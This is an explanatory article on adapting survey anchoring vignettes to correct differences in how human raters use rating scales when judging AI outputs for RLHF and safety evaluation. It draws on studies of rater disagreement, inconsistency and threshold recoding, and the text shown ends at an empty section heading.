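# Anchoring vignettes for making human ratings of AI outputs comparable across raters

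## Why can two people's ratings of the same AI answer not simply be compared?

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person or case that everyone in a survey rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Because everyone rates the same description, differences in their ratings help researchers measure and correct for differences in how people use the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the technique in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for surveys on topics such as health and political influence, where the same answer can mean different things in different countries.

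Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem. They ask thousands of people to rate their models' answers, and one person may give a 4 out of 5 for harm to an answer that another would give a 2. If every rater also judged the same fixed set of AI outputs, those differences might show up in the same way. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this, so the case for it rests on surveys, expert ratings and studies of the people who rate AI.

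### Where the ratings go

The best-known use of these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version in three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. Next, they show raters two or more outputs for the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In the last stage, the language model generates outputs, the reward model gives each one a single numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person needs to rate the outputs in this stage. If the reward model has learned rater habits unrelated to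 the quality of the outputs, those habits now shape the language model too.

Most of the raters behind the popular models work for pay. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes professional raters who are recruited and managed by specialist vendors and follow long written instructions. Companies also collect judgements from ordinary users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, with experienced software engineers for the code and people with relevant degrees for the science. AI systems now supply part of the feedback that people once gave, though according to Lambert the exact mix behind the latest models is unknown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*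 that human preferences nevertheless remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

Safety evaluation tests a model for harmful behaviour. Models produce far more outputs than people can read, so researchers often have another language model grade them and check that grader against human labels on a sample. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that combine text and images, used a sample of 300 conversations, and the grader's safety decision matched the human one in 89.7% of them. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the automated labels, and their grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93%. In such comparisons, the human label counts as the right answer. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, object that this kind of reporting combines the thing judged, the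 question and the rater into a single score, so a fault in any of them can go unnoticed.

Raters give their judgements in four main formats. The first is a numerical rating of a single output, such as a score from 1 to 5. The second is a safe/unsafe label. The primary safety metric in OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, a document on its GPT-5.6 model, is "not_unsafe", which checks that the model produced nothing the relevant OpenAI policy disallows. The third is a choice between two outputs, which is what reward models usually learn from. The fourth also records the strength of the preference. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference chose from six options, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" to Response 2 being much better, or marked both responses as invalid.

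Developers often convert ratings from one format to another. Lambert notes that an early Anthropic project collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then kept only which output won. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), people scored the severity of harm from 1 to 5, and a cut-off then turned the scores into an "unsafe" label. These conversions can change the result. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people judged the same material twice, once by rating each output separately and once by choosing between two. The direct choice matched the one implied by the same person's ratings in only 60% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but in 12% of cases the preference reversed.

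### Latent levels and thresholds

All four formats are meant to measure how harmful or how helpful an output is, which nobody observes directly. The position of a person, case or output on such a quality is usually called its latent level. Liu and colleagues describe the reward in RLHF this way, as an unobserved quantity that developers infer from raters' choices. To report a latent level in categories, a person needs thresholds, the points at which one category ends and the next begins.

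King and colleagues explain thresholds with an example about age. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, a young adult or a child, instead of asking for their date of birth. In a country where people die young, respondents might call anyone over 40 elderly. In the United States the cutoff would be much higher. A 45-year-old would then be elderly in the first country and middle-aged in the second, and a researcher who saw only the answers could easily conclude that the wrong country had the older population. People know their own age, the latent level in this example, so the whole difference comes from where they put the thresholds.

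Ratings of harm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two raters perceive harmfulness identically, on a range from 0 to 100, but rate it on a scale from 1 to 5. The first rater places the four thresholds between ratings at 10, 20, 40 and 70, and the second places them at 30, 60, 80 and 95. An output at level 50 gets a 4 from the first rater and a 2 from the second. If the second rater instead judges a worse output, at level 65, it gets a 3. The milder output then has the higher harm rating, even though both raters perceive harm identically.

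It is normal for different people to judge different outputs. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities from 1,095 people, each of whom saw five outputs. Each output had about three raters on average, so one or two people with unusual thresholds could move its score a long way.

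The formats differ in how much the ratings depend on each rater's thresholds. A safe/unsafe label depends entirely on one threshold. If one of the two imaginary raters says "unsafe" from 40 and the other from 80, they will disagree about every output in between. Asking only which of two outputs is worse avoids this problem, because both raters would pick the same one if shown the outputs at 50 and 65 together. But if raters must also say whether an output is "slightly" or "much" better, their answers again depend on thresholds, this time for the size of the difference.

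Common measures of agreement can miss differences in how people use a rating scale. *Chain of Risk* reports correlations between human severity scores of 0.74 for a model's written reasoning and 0.78 for its final answers. A correlation shows whether two people's scores rise and fall together, and it would be perfect even if one person scored everything one point higher. The direction of disagreements is more informative. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human labels 14 times, and in 13 of those cases it labelled a response safe when people had labelled it unsafe. Either a higher threshold for "unsafe" or a failure to recognise certain kinds of harm would produce that pattern, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish them.

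### Four ways to disagree

Different thresholds are only one reason two people rate the same output differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model a safety rating as two steps. A rater first perceives a degree of severity, which may differ from what another rater perceives, and then turns it into a score. Before either step, the rater has to interpret the question, and chance can affect the rating at any stage.

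Differences in scale use arise in the last step, when raters turn their perceptions into scores. Mishra and colleagues point out that some raters may use only the ends of the scale. HelpSteer3-Preference may contain an example of whole groups using the scale differently. Raters from one vendor, Scale AI, judged general questions, science and code, and their verdicts cluster around "better". Raters from another, Translated, judged material in languages other than English, and their verdicts cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's raters had learned, from explicit training or otherwise, to give strong judgements, while Translated's raters hedged more. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the outputs. Because the two groups judged different material, the data cannot show which explanation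 is right.

Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The second rater would then give a warm reply with little information a high score and the first would give it a low one, even if they used the same thresholds. Repeating the question would not expose the problem, because each rater would give the same answer again.

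Two raters may also rate an answer differently because their values differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One output replies that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other suggests some methods. Raters who understand the task and use the scale in the same way can still prefer different outputs, because they disagree about how people may treat animals or about when an AI system should decline a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements in the two collections they studied, and that raters' mistakes explain far fewer. However, the researchers assigned these causes themselves after examining samples of disagreements, so the causes are plausible but may not be the raters' actual reasons.

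Random error occurs when the same person gives the same output different ratings for no apparent reason. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored one exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had written "Hello" and the model had offered to help. Such errors tend to cancel out over many ratings if they have no direction, but inconsistency can come with a bias. In a separate collection of harm ratings, the same researchers found that less consistent raters also gave lower scores on average.

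We cannot tell from a gap between two ratings which of these causes produced it. Ali and colleagues found that men rated outputs as 18% less toxic than women did. Perhaps men set a higher threshold for calling something "toxic", understand the word more narrowly, or object to less. Each cause calls for a different response. Clearer instructions help if raters read the question differently, and more ratings help with random error. A disagreement in values is not an error, and a correction that treated the objecting rater as merely strict would remove a real objection from the data. Anchoring vignettes are a tool only for correcting differences in how raters use the scale.

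### Differential item functioning and the idea of a vignette

Survey researchers call these problems differential item functioning, or DIF. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able people have unequal chances of answering it correctly. A rating question has DIF if people systematically answer it differently when they are at the same underlying level of what it measures, or are judging something at the same level.

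The condition about the same level is essential, since two groups may give different answers simply because they differ. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on a case where a real difference is hard to believe. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of self-reported illness, while people in Bihar, who have poor medical facilities and short lives, report very little illness. Taken at face value, these answers would mean that people in Bihar are healthier.

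Differential item functioning (DIF) arises when people set different thresholds between rating categories, and also when they read the question differently. King and colleagues aim to correct only the differences in thresholds. They assume that everyone understands the question in the same way, and rely on careful wording and pretesting to make that true.

With anchoring vignettes, researchers ask respondents to rate themselves and several hypothetical people on the same scale. The person in a vignette has the same latent level whoever is reading, so systematic differences in the vignette ratings must come from respondents' thresholds, and researchers can use these differences to adjust the self-ratings. In AI feedback, the equivalent anchor would be a fixed prompt and output that all raters judge, or a fixed pair of outputs for comparisons. If the raters from Scale AI and Translated had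 judged some of the same pairs, their answers would have shown whether one group needs a larger difference before it says "much better", provided that both groups saw the same difference in those pairs.

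## How much do raters of AI outputs differ in how they use the scale?

To measure differences in scale use, researchers need several people to rate the same AI outputs. Otherwise, one rater's average score may be lower only because that rater saw worse outputs. Results from studies that meet this condition range from large gaps between raters to almost none.

### Variation between raters

One of the largest gaps between raters appears in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), a small study in which eight language models summarised sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. The three raters each scored every output, for a total of 6,960 ratings, and their averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35.

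Differences between the three raters' averages accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, the choice of sentence for 18.8%, and the choice of model for only 0.7%. The best and worst models were just 0.34 points apart. The raters' strictness could not favour any model in this study because all three people rated all eight models. But if the most generous rater had judged one model's outputs and the harshest rater another's, the first model would have gained about 1.5 points, more than four times the actual gap between the best and worst models.

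The three raters would hardly agree even after a simple correction for these averages. The correlations between their scores, which ignore any constant difference in strictness, were about 0.17. They also seem to have valued different things. One rater's score rose by about a third of a point for each extra emoji, while another's barely changed. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. Having them rate more sentences would not solve this, because a rater who likes long strings of emojis will like them in every sentence. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters.

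Results from three people on an unusual task are weak evidence about raters in general, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.939. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that falls if one person scores consistently higher than another, was 0.996 for the average of all nine raters. That implies about 0.965 for a single rater, so differences between raters and random error together made up only about 4% of the variation. The single-rater figure for the emoji scores was 0.116. Precise criteria, shared training or obvious differences in quality could each produce agreement as close as the nine raters', which would leave anchors little to correct.

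Dsouza and Kovatchev's ratings fall between these extremes. Their raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored the quality of AI answers from 1 to 5. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions general. Two people rated each answer. Their scores matched 36% of the time, differed by one point another 36% of the time, and differed by three or four points about 10% of the time. With only two raters per answer, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement came from some people being stricter than others.

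The same people also chose between pairs of answers. In 19% of pairs, the two raters preferred opposite answers, which different thresholds cannot explain. Agreement was also lower for the choices than for the ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 against 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If different thresholds had been the main cause of disagreement, the raters should have agreed more on the choices, although choosing between two answers to the same prompt may also be a harder judgement.

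### How groups respond to severity

Mishra and colleagues studied scale use more directly by asking whether a rater's higher scores reliably mean more severe violations. They used two public datasets. In the first, people from 30 demographic groups, each a combination of gender, ethnicity and age group, rated the harm of AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 to 4. Experts following written guidelines labelled the same material safe or unsafe. The second contains toxicity ratings of 107,620 online comments rather than AI outputs.

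True severity cannot be observed directly, so the researchers compared the scores with either the experts' labels or the scores of other raters, divided into safe and unsafe at each point of the scale in turn. They then calculated two measures of how a rater or group responds to severity.

The first measure, monotonic precision area, is based on the share of items at each score from 0 to 4 that are unsafe according to the reference. It is high if this share rises clearly from one score to the next. For a hypothetical rater whose shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the measure is 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. If the shares were instead 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, it would fall to 0.47, because a 3 from this rater would indicate no more danger than a 1.

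The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures, so a rater who gives most items a 2 will do badly, even if the few exceptions are all above 2 for unsafe items and below 2 for safe ones.

A group's apparent responsiveness depends partly on whose judgement serves as the standard. The groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision area against the experts' labels, but their weighted recall area was similar to that of other groups. They could tell unsafe images from safe ones about as well as the other groups, but their higher scores corresponded less closely to greater severity as the experts defined it. When the other raters' scores were the standard, the groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest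 that the crowd's overall judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it.

The differences between groups of raters varied with the type of violation. For sexual content, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision area of the five ethnic groups, at 0.34 against 0.45 for White raters. For violent content, they had the second highest, at 0.29 against 0.31 for the highest group. Similarly, the oldest raters were the most responsive of the age groups to sexual content and the least responsive to violence. Differences in what people consider severe, or in how closely the experts' guidelines match their views, would explain these reversals better than a group's general habits with the five-point scale, which should appear whatever the images contained.

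However, the measures alone cannot separate scale use from values. In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues created raters with a reasonable sense of severity and then moved some of their scores down the scale. Weighted recall area dropped significantly, although the raters' perception of the items had not changed. A real rater who disagreed with the experts about which images are unsafe could get the same result. Mishra and colleagues list response habits and a different view of severity as possible reasons for low results on the measures. They recommend inspecting the items and adding qualitative research to find out why groups differ, because the measures cannot show this.

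The measures can also be applied to individuals, but the published results are for groups, and each group's score for an item is the one its members gave most often. Using the most common score hides a lot of disagreement within groups. Agreement within the broad ethnic, age and gender groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.23 to 0.25. Two people from the same group were therefore hardly more likely to agree than two people from different groups, and adjusting a whole group's scores would leave most of the disagreement in place.

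### Raters who contradict themselves

Some of the variation between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, which contains people's scores, on a scale up to 100, for answers in conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful it would be to answer them, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

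The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by the similarity of their prompts, and the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the others, a rater may have had a good reason to score the two answers differently. A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, and the researchers do not reconcile the two rates.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because the researchers considered only three of its seven pairs of prompts equivalent. One of the other pairs combines a question about how a school records and shares grades with one about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. The researchers expected people to find the second more harmful, and its average score was 23 points higher. Yet a rater who scored it 20 points higher counts as inconsistent in the 36%. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores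 differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

That is still a lot of inconsistency, and some examples are extreme. Two prompts asked, in slightly different technical language, how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One person gave the first 100 and the second 0. But the average score also fell, from 80 to 65, so the wording seems to have shifted many raters' scores in the same direction. Averaging over more people does not remove that kind of effect.

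The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. These include the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100, and an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching that one person scored 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and gave a score because the task required one. They attribute another 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot. One of these cases involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

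The researchers classified these cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They had no direct evidence of what the raters were thinking. They also examined only cases where the scores had changed, so the 25 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

### Consistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of consistency when they linked inconsistency to lower harm scores. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of prompts. People whose scores varied little within themes counted as consistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

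This measure does not test whether people repeat their answers, because some prompts within a theme are more harmful than others. Raters who differ only in their thresholds could produce the same pattern. Suppose two raters perceive harm identically, and each scores a prompt 100 if its perceived harm is above their threshold and 0 otherwise. They perceive the harm of two weapons prompts as 50 and 90, and of two privacy prompts as 10 and 40. A rater with a threshold of 45 scores the weapons prompts 100 and 100, and a rater with a threshold of 80 scores them 0 and 100. Both score the privacy prompts 0 and 0. The second rater looks less consistent and has a lower average, but both follow a fixed rule. Nobody has shown that this happened in PluriHarms, but the published correlation does not rule it out.

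Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the overall average rating by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract says that filtering out the least consistent raters "shifts mean ratings by over 13 points", but that figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves.

The abstract also reports that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more detailed results come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from having different people vote on borderline prompts. A panel of five can reach a different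 verdict depending on who is on it, but the simulation does not show which verdict is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Inconsistency is also distinct from a stable difference in scale use. Raters who always set a high threshold for "harmful", or who steadily apply their own reading of a word, will give the same answer every time, so repeating a question won't reveal how they differ from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding raters who read a word differently, such as interviews or DIF analysis. Their results also suggest that inconsistency depends little on the rater. It varied far more between themes than between people, and neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted it well.

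### Missing preferences or ordinary randomness

Survey researchers have argued for decades about why people change their answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many respondents have no real opinion on the issues they are asked about. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea of non-attitudes from him. Other researchers blamed badly designed questions. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations as the main cause. Gary King also led the development of anchoring vignettes.

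Jenke and King asked people the same question twice in one survey, separated by other questions so that they wouldn't notice the repetition. Most of the questions offered a choice between two political candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin each time. Even fairly consistent respondents could produce this rate. If each person gives their usual answer with probability p, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p), which is about 23% when p is 0.87.

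Jenke and King tested whether poor questions caused the instability by improving the wording of four questions from a major American election survey. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on how often people changed their answers. They also tested whether people switched because they lacked a preference, by telling them which option was better for them. In one experiment, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and then voted for four separate offices. Choosing A every time gives the best odds, but 45% of respondents split their votes. The average across eight such experiments was about half. Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness that is a normal part of human decisions. However, splitting votes is not quite the same as changing an answer, and some respondents may have been hedging.

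If Jenke and King are right, a changed score is weak evidence that a rater had no preference. Some of the 25 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues classified as non-attitudes might be ordinary randomness, perhaps made worse by haste. In one of Jenke and King's studies, people who spent two seconds on a question changed their answers about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The rate fell as they took longer and levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. People also changed their answers more often when questions were complicated. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. Scoring a long AI answer out of 100 for something as abstract as helpfulness seems closer to the regulation question, although Jenke and King studied survey answers, not ratings of AI outputs.

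The two papers also differ over what to do about unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. Jenke and King also favour removing respondents who answer too fast or say they were preoccupied before they began, but warn that the results then describe only the people who remain. They expect considerable instability even among those people, which would make any one person's thresholds harder to estimate from a few anchors. Their warning about removing respondents matters particularly for harm ratings, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. Removing them would make the labels stricter, whether or not their leniency was a mistake.

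## How do anchoring vignettes make ratings comparable?

King and colleagues developed a simple recoding of the answers and a statistical model, both of which use vignette ratings to correct for respondents' thresholds.

### What respondents answer

Their main example is political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in what their government does. The survey includes five short stories about people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks it would be "futile" to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help but have put industrial development first. Moses cannot vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and "suffers in silence, hoping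 something will be done in the future".

After each story, respondents rate how much say the person in it has in getting the government to address issues that interest that person, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They also answer the same question about themselves. All five people have the same problem, so the stories differ mainly in how much influence each person has, from Alison with the most to Moses with the least. King and colleagues advise changing the names to suit the respondent's sex and culture, because respondents should think of these people as similar to themselves in every way except influence.

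They also recommend asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a set of frequently asked questions about the method, explains that respondents who read the vignettes from best to worst may just put one in each category, and that reading the vignettes first could change how people rate themselves. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, a later paper, treats this effect on self-ratings as useful, because the examples help respondents understand what the question means.

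King and colleagues tried asking people directly which vignette they most resembled, but respondents had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind at once. In the experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, combining the vignettes and the self-rating in one direct comparison also made the answers less consistent and less informative.

### The two assumptions

*Anchoring Vignettes* expresses the correction as a subtraction. Let A be the respondent's actual level and DIF the distortion caused by how they use the scale. Leaving random error aside, differences in self-ratings reflect DIF + A and differences in vignette ratings reflect only DIF, so (DIF + A) − DIF = A. The subtraction works only if two assumptions hold.

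**Response consistency** is the assumption that each person uses the response categories in the same way when rating themselves as when rating the people in the vignettes. Thresholds can differ between respondents, and between questions for the same respondent, but each respondent must use the same thresholds for a self-rating and its vignettes. King and colleagues give the example of respondents who feel inferior to the people in the vignettes. These respondents might set a higher threshold for having "a lot of say" themselves than for Alison having it, and the threshold estimated from the vignettes would then be wrong for their self-ratings.

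**Vignette equivalence** is the assumption that all respondents perceive the level in any one vignette in the same way and on the same single dimension, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents read a story as being about influence through elections, as the researchers intended, and others read it as being about influence through personal connections.

King and colleagues considered using a vignette that described a healthy person as someone who can run 20 km. In interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people found running that far so strange that they doubted the runner's sanity, and they judged this person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km. If researchers had used the vignette, they would have mistaken this difference in perception for a strict standard of health and wrongly adjusted these respondents' self-ratings upwards.

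The need for vignette equivalence also explains why the method does not work for school exams. An exam anchor would have to be a question on which all test takers had identical knowledge, because otherwise their answers to it would depend partly on the ability the exam is meant to measure. *Anchoring Vignettes* calls this requirement infeasible.

The correction can help even when response consistency is imperfect. If the distortion is DIFs in self-ratings and DIFv in vignette ratings, the corrected answer is the actual level A plus (DIFs − DIFv). If a respondent overstates their own influence by 1 point and that of people in vignettes by 0.7, the correction reduces the error from 1 to 0.3. But if they overstate their own influence by 0.2 and other people's by 0.8, the corrected answer is 0.6 too low, a larger error than the original 0.2. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that such cases should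 be rare, because the same person with the same biases answers both questions. This is plausible, but only tests of the assumptions can establish it.

### Recoding the answers

The simple method replaces each self-rating with its position relative to the same person's vignette ratings. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions, because a self-rating can equal any of the J vignette ratings or fall into one of the J + 1 ranges below, between and above them. With three vignettes, position 1 is below the lowest vignette rating, 2 is equal to it, 3 is between the lowest and the middle ratings, and so on up to 7, which is above the highest.

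The same procedure would work for ratings of AI outputs, with anchors in place of vignettes. The two imaginary raters from earlier have harm thresholds of 10, 20, 40 and 70 for the first, and 30, 60, 80 and 95 for the second. Both rate three anchors with harm levels of 15, 50 and 90. Each then rates one new output, with a harm level of 50 for the first rater and 65 for the second.

| | Mild anchor (15) | Middle anchor (50) | Severe anchor (90) | New output | Position of new output |
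|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 (equal to the middle anchor) |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 (between middle and severe) |

The raw ratings make the first rater's output look worse than the second's, at 4 against 3. The recoded positions correctly reverse that order, since the first output's harm level is 50 and the second's is 65. A researcher needs only the ratings and the order of the anchors to get this result, and doesn't have to know the thresholds or the harm levels.

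But the recoding can go wrong when an output gets the same rating as an anchor. The first rater gives a 4 to everything between 40 and 70. If that rater's new output were at 68 and the second rater's at 62, the table would be the same, but the first output would now be more harmful. A rating strictly above or below an anchor is more informative. If there is no random error and both assumptions hold, an output that one rater puts above the middle anchor must be more harmful than an output that another rater puts below it.

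King and colleagues state that the recoding requires only response consistency and vignette equivalence. These two assumptions are enough to place an answer relative to the person's own vignette ratings, but, as the example shows, they do not always justify ranking position 5 above position 4. In *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, Wand (2013) set out to derive the assumptions needed to make such comparisons credible.

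For ratings on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, there is a version with simple arithmetic. King and colleagues use it to explain the logic of their statistical model. Suppose each person stretches and shifts the scale in their own way but makes no random errors. If two vignettes define the points 0 and 1 on a common scale, the corrected level is

μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where y is the rating to be corrected and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's ratings of the lower and higher vignettes. A rater who scores two anchors 20 and 60 and an output 50 puts that output at 0.75. A rater who scores the anchors 50 and 90 and another output 70 puts it at 0.5. The second output has the higher raw score but the lower corrected one.

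Random error is a serious problem for this formula if a rater scores the anchors close together. With anchors at 50 and 55, a 5-point slip in the output's score would move its corrected level by one unit, the whole distance between the anchors. Slips of that size are common. In PluriHarms, the same person often gave scores more than 15 points apart to prompts that the researchers considered equivalent.

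### Ties and misordered vignettes

The recoding is straightforward if a person rates every vignette differently and in the expected order. Many people give tied or out-of-order ratings, so King and colleagues record a range of possible positions for them. With two vignettes, they check five statements: the answer is below the lower vignette (position 1), equal to it (2), between the two (3), equal to the higher one (4), or above it (5). The range runs from the lowest to the highest position whose statement is true.

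The following table applies this rule to a rater who gives both anchors a 3 and to another who rates the mild anchor above the severe one.

| Mild anchor | Severe anchor | New output | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A tie between anchors matters only if the output gets the same rating as they do. Misordered anchors are more damaging because an output rated between them is both below the mild anchor and above the severe one, which leaves every position from 1 to 5 possible.

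Such problems were common in a survey of political freedom that Wand, King and Lau use as an example in *anchors*, a guide to their software. The 3,500 respondents rated six vignettes on a five-point scale, so each had to give at least two vignettes the same rating. The most common pattern was to give all six the same rating, which 233 people did. Only 773 respondents used at least two different ratings and put no vignette out of the intended order.

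The researchers' own ordering of the vignettes was part of the problem. They had expected respondents to see Kay, who publishes criticism of the government in newspapers, as freer than Michael, who speaks his mind although he knows that the authorities frown on criticism. But 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer, and the rest rated them equally. When Wand and colleagues swapped the order of this pair and one other, the number of respondents with no misorderings rose to 1,246, which is still only 36% of the sample.

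Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15-year-old students to find out why people give tied or misordered ratings. They identified six causes, which they grouped under unfamiliarity with the format, different interpretations of the content, and differences in how the students processed information. Different interpretations of the content may mean that vignette equivalence has failed. But a student confused by the format may still understand the person in the story well, so a misordering alone doesn't prove that the vignette is bad.

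Researchers must then decide how to count a respondent whose position could be anything from 2 to 4. They could leave the person out, but that loses information and can distort the results if people with ties differ from everyone else. King and colleagues originally divided each such person equally among the possible positions, a third to each in this case. King later called this approach "wrong, but simple" in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007).

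King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, introduced an improved method that uses what is known about similar people. They start with ordered probit, a standard model that uses characteristics such as age and education to predict the probability of each answer on an ordered scale. They extend it so that it can also be fitted to respondents with a range of positions. The method then divides each of these respondents among their possible positions in proportion to the predicted probabilities. For example, if a respondent's range is 2 to 4 and the model predicts a 10% chance of position 2, 20% of position 3 and 10% of position 4, the respondent counts as 25% at position 2, 50% at position 3 and 25% at position 4. People with a single position keep it, whatever the model predicts, which limits the damage if the model is wrong.

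### Choosing the vignettes

A vignette is useful only if it distinguishes between respondents. King gives the example of Bob, who ran two marathons last week. Almost everyone would rate their own health below Bob's, so researchers would learn little about how respondents differ. Similarly, both imaginary raters would give a 5 to an anchor at harm level 98 and a 1 to an anchor at level 5, so those anchors would not show that their thresholds differ. The anchor at 50 does, because one rater gives it a 4 and the other a 2.

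King and Wand measure how well a set of vignettes separates people with entropy, a measure of how evenly respondents spread across the positions:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ)

pⱼ is the share of respondents at position j, and the sum covers all positions. Entropy is zero if everyone is at the same position and reaches its maximum, ln(2J + 1), if every position has an equal share. King chose entropy over other measures of spread because, when an added vignette splits a position in two, entropy increases by exactly the information gained from the split.

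When some respondents have a range of positions, the share of respondents at each position is uncertain. The probit model can estimate these shares. A more cautious option is to assign the uncertain respondents to positions so that entropy is as low as possible. This minimum entropy measures the information that is certain to be in the data. King recommends testing many vignettes in a pilot survey, calculating both entropy figures for every possible subset of vignettes, and weighing the information against the cost of asking more questions.

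More vignettes do not always help, because each one can add ties and misorderings. With four of the political freedom vignettes, 1,013 of the 3,500 respondents had a range of positions. Removing one of the four reduced that number to 532 and lowered minimum entropy only slightly, from 1.90 to 1.85. Using all six vignettes instead of four would have nearly doubled the number of ties. In Chinese data on sleep quality, King found that one vignette could be better than three.

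### A model of thresholds

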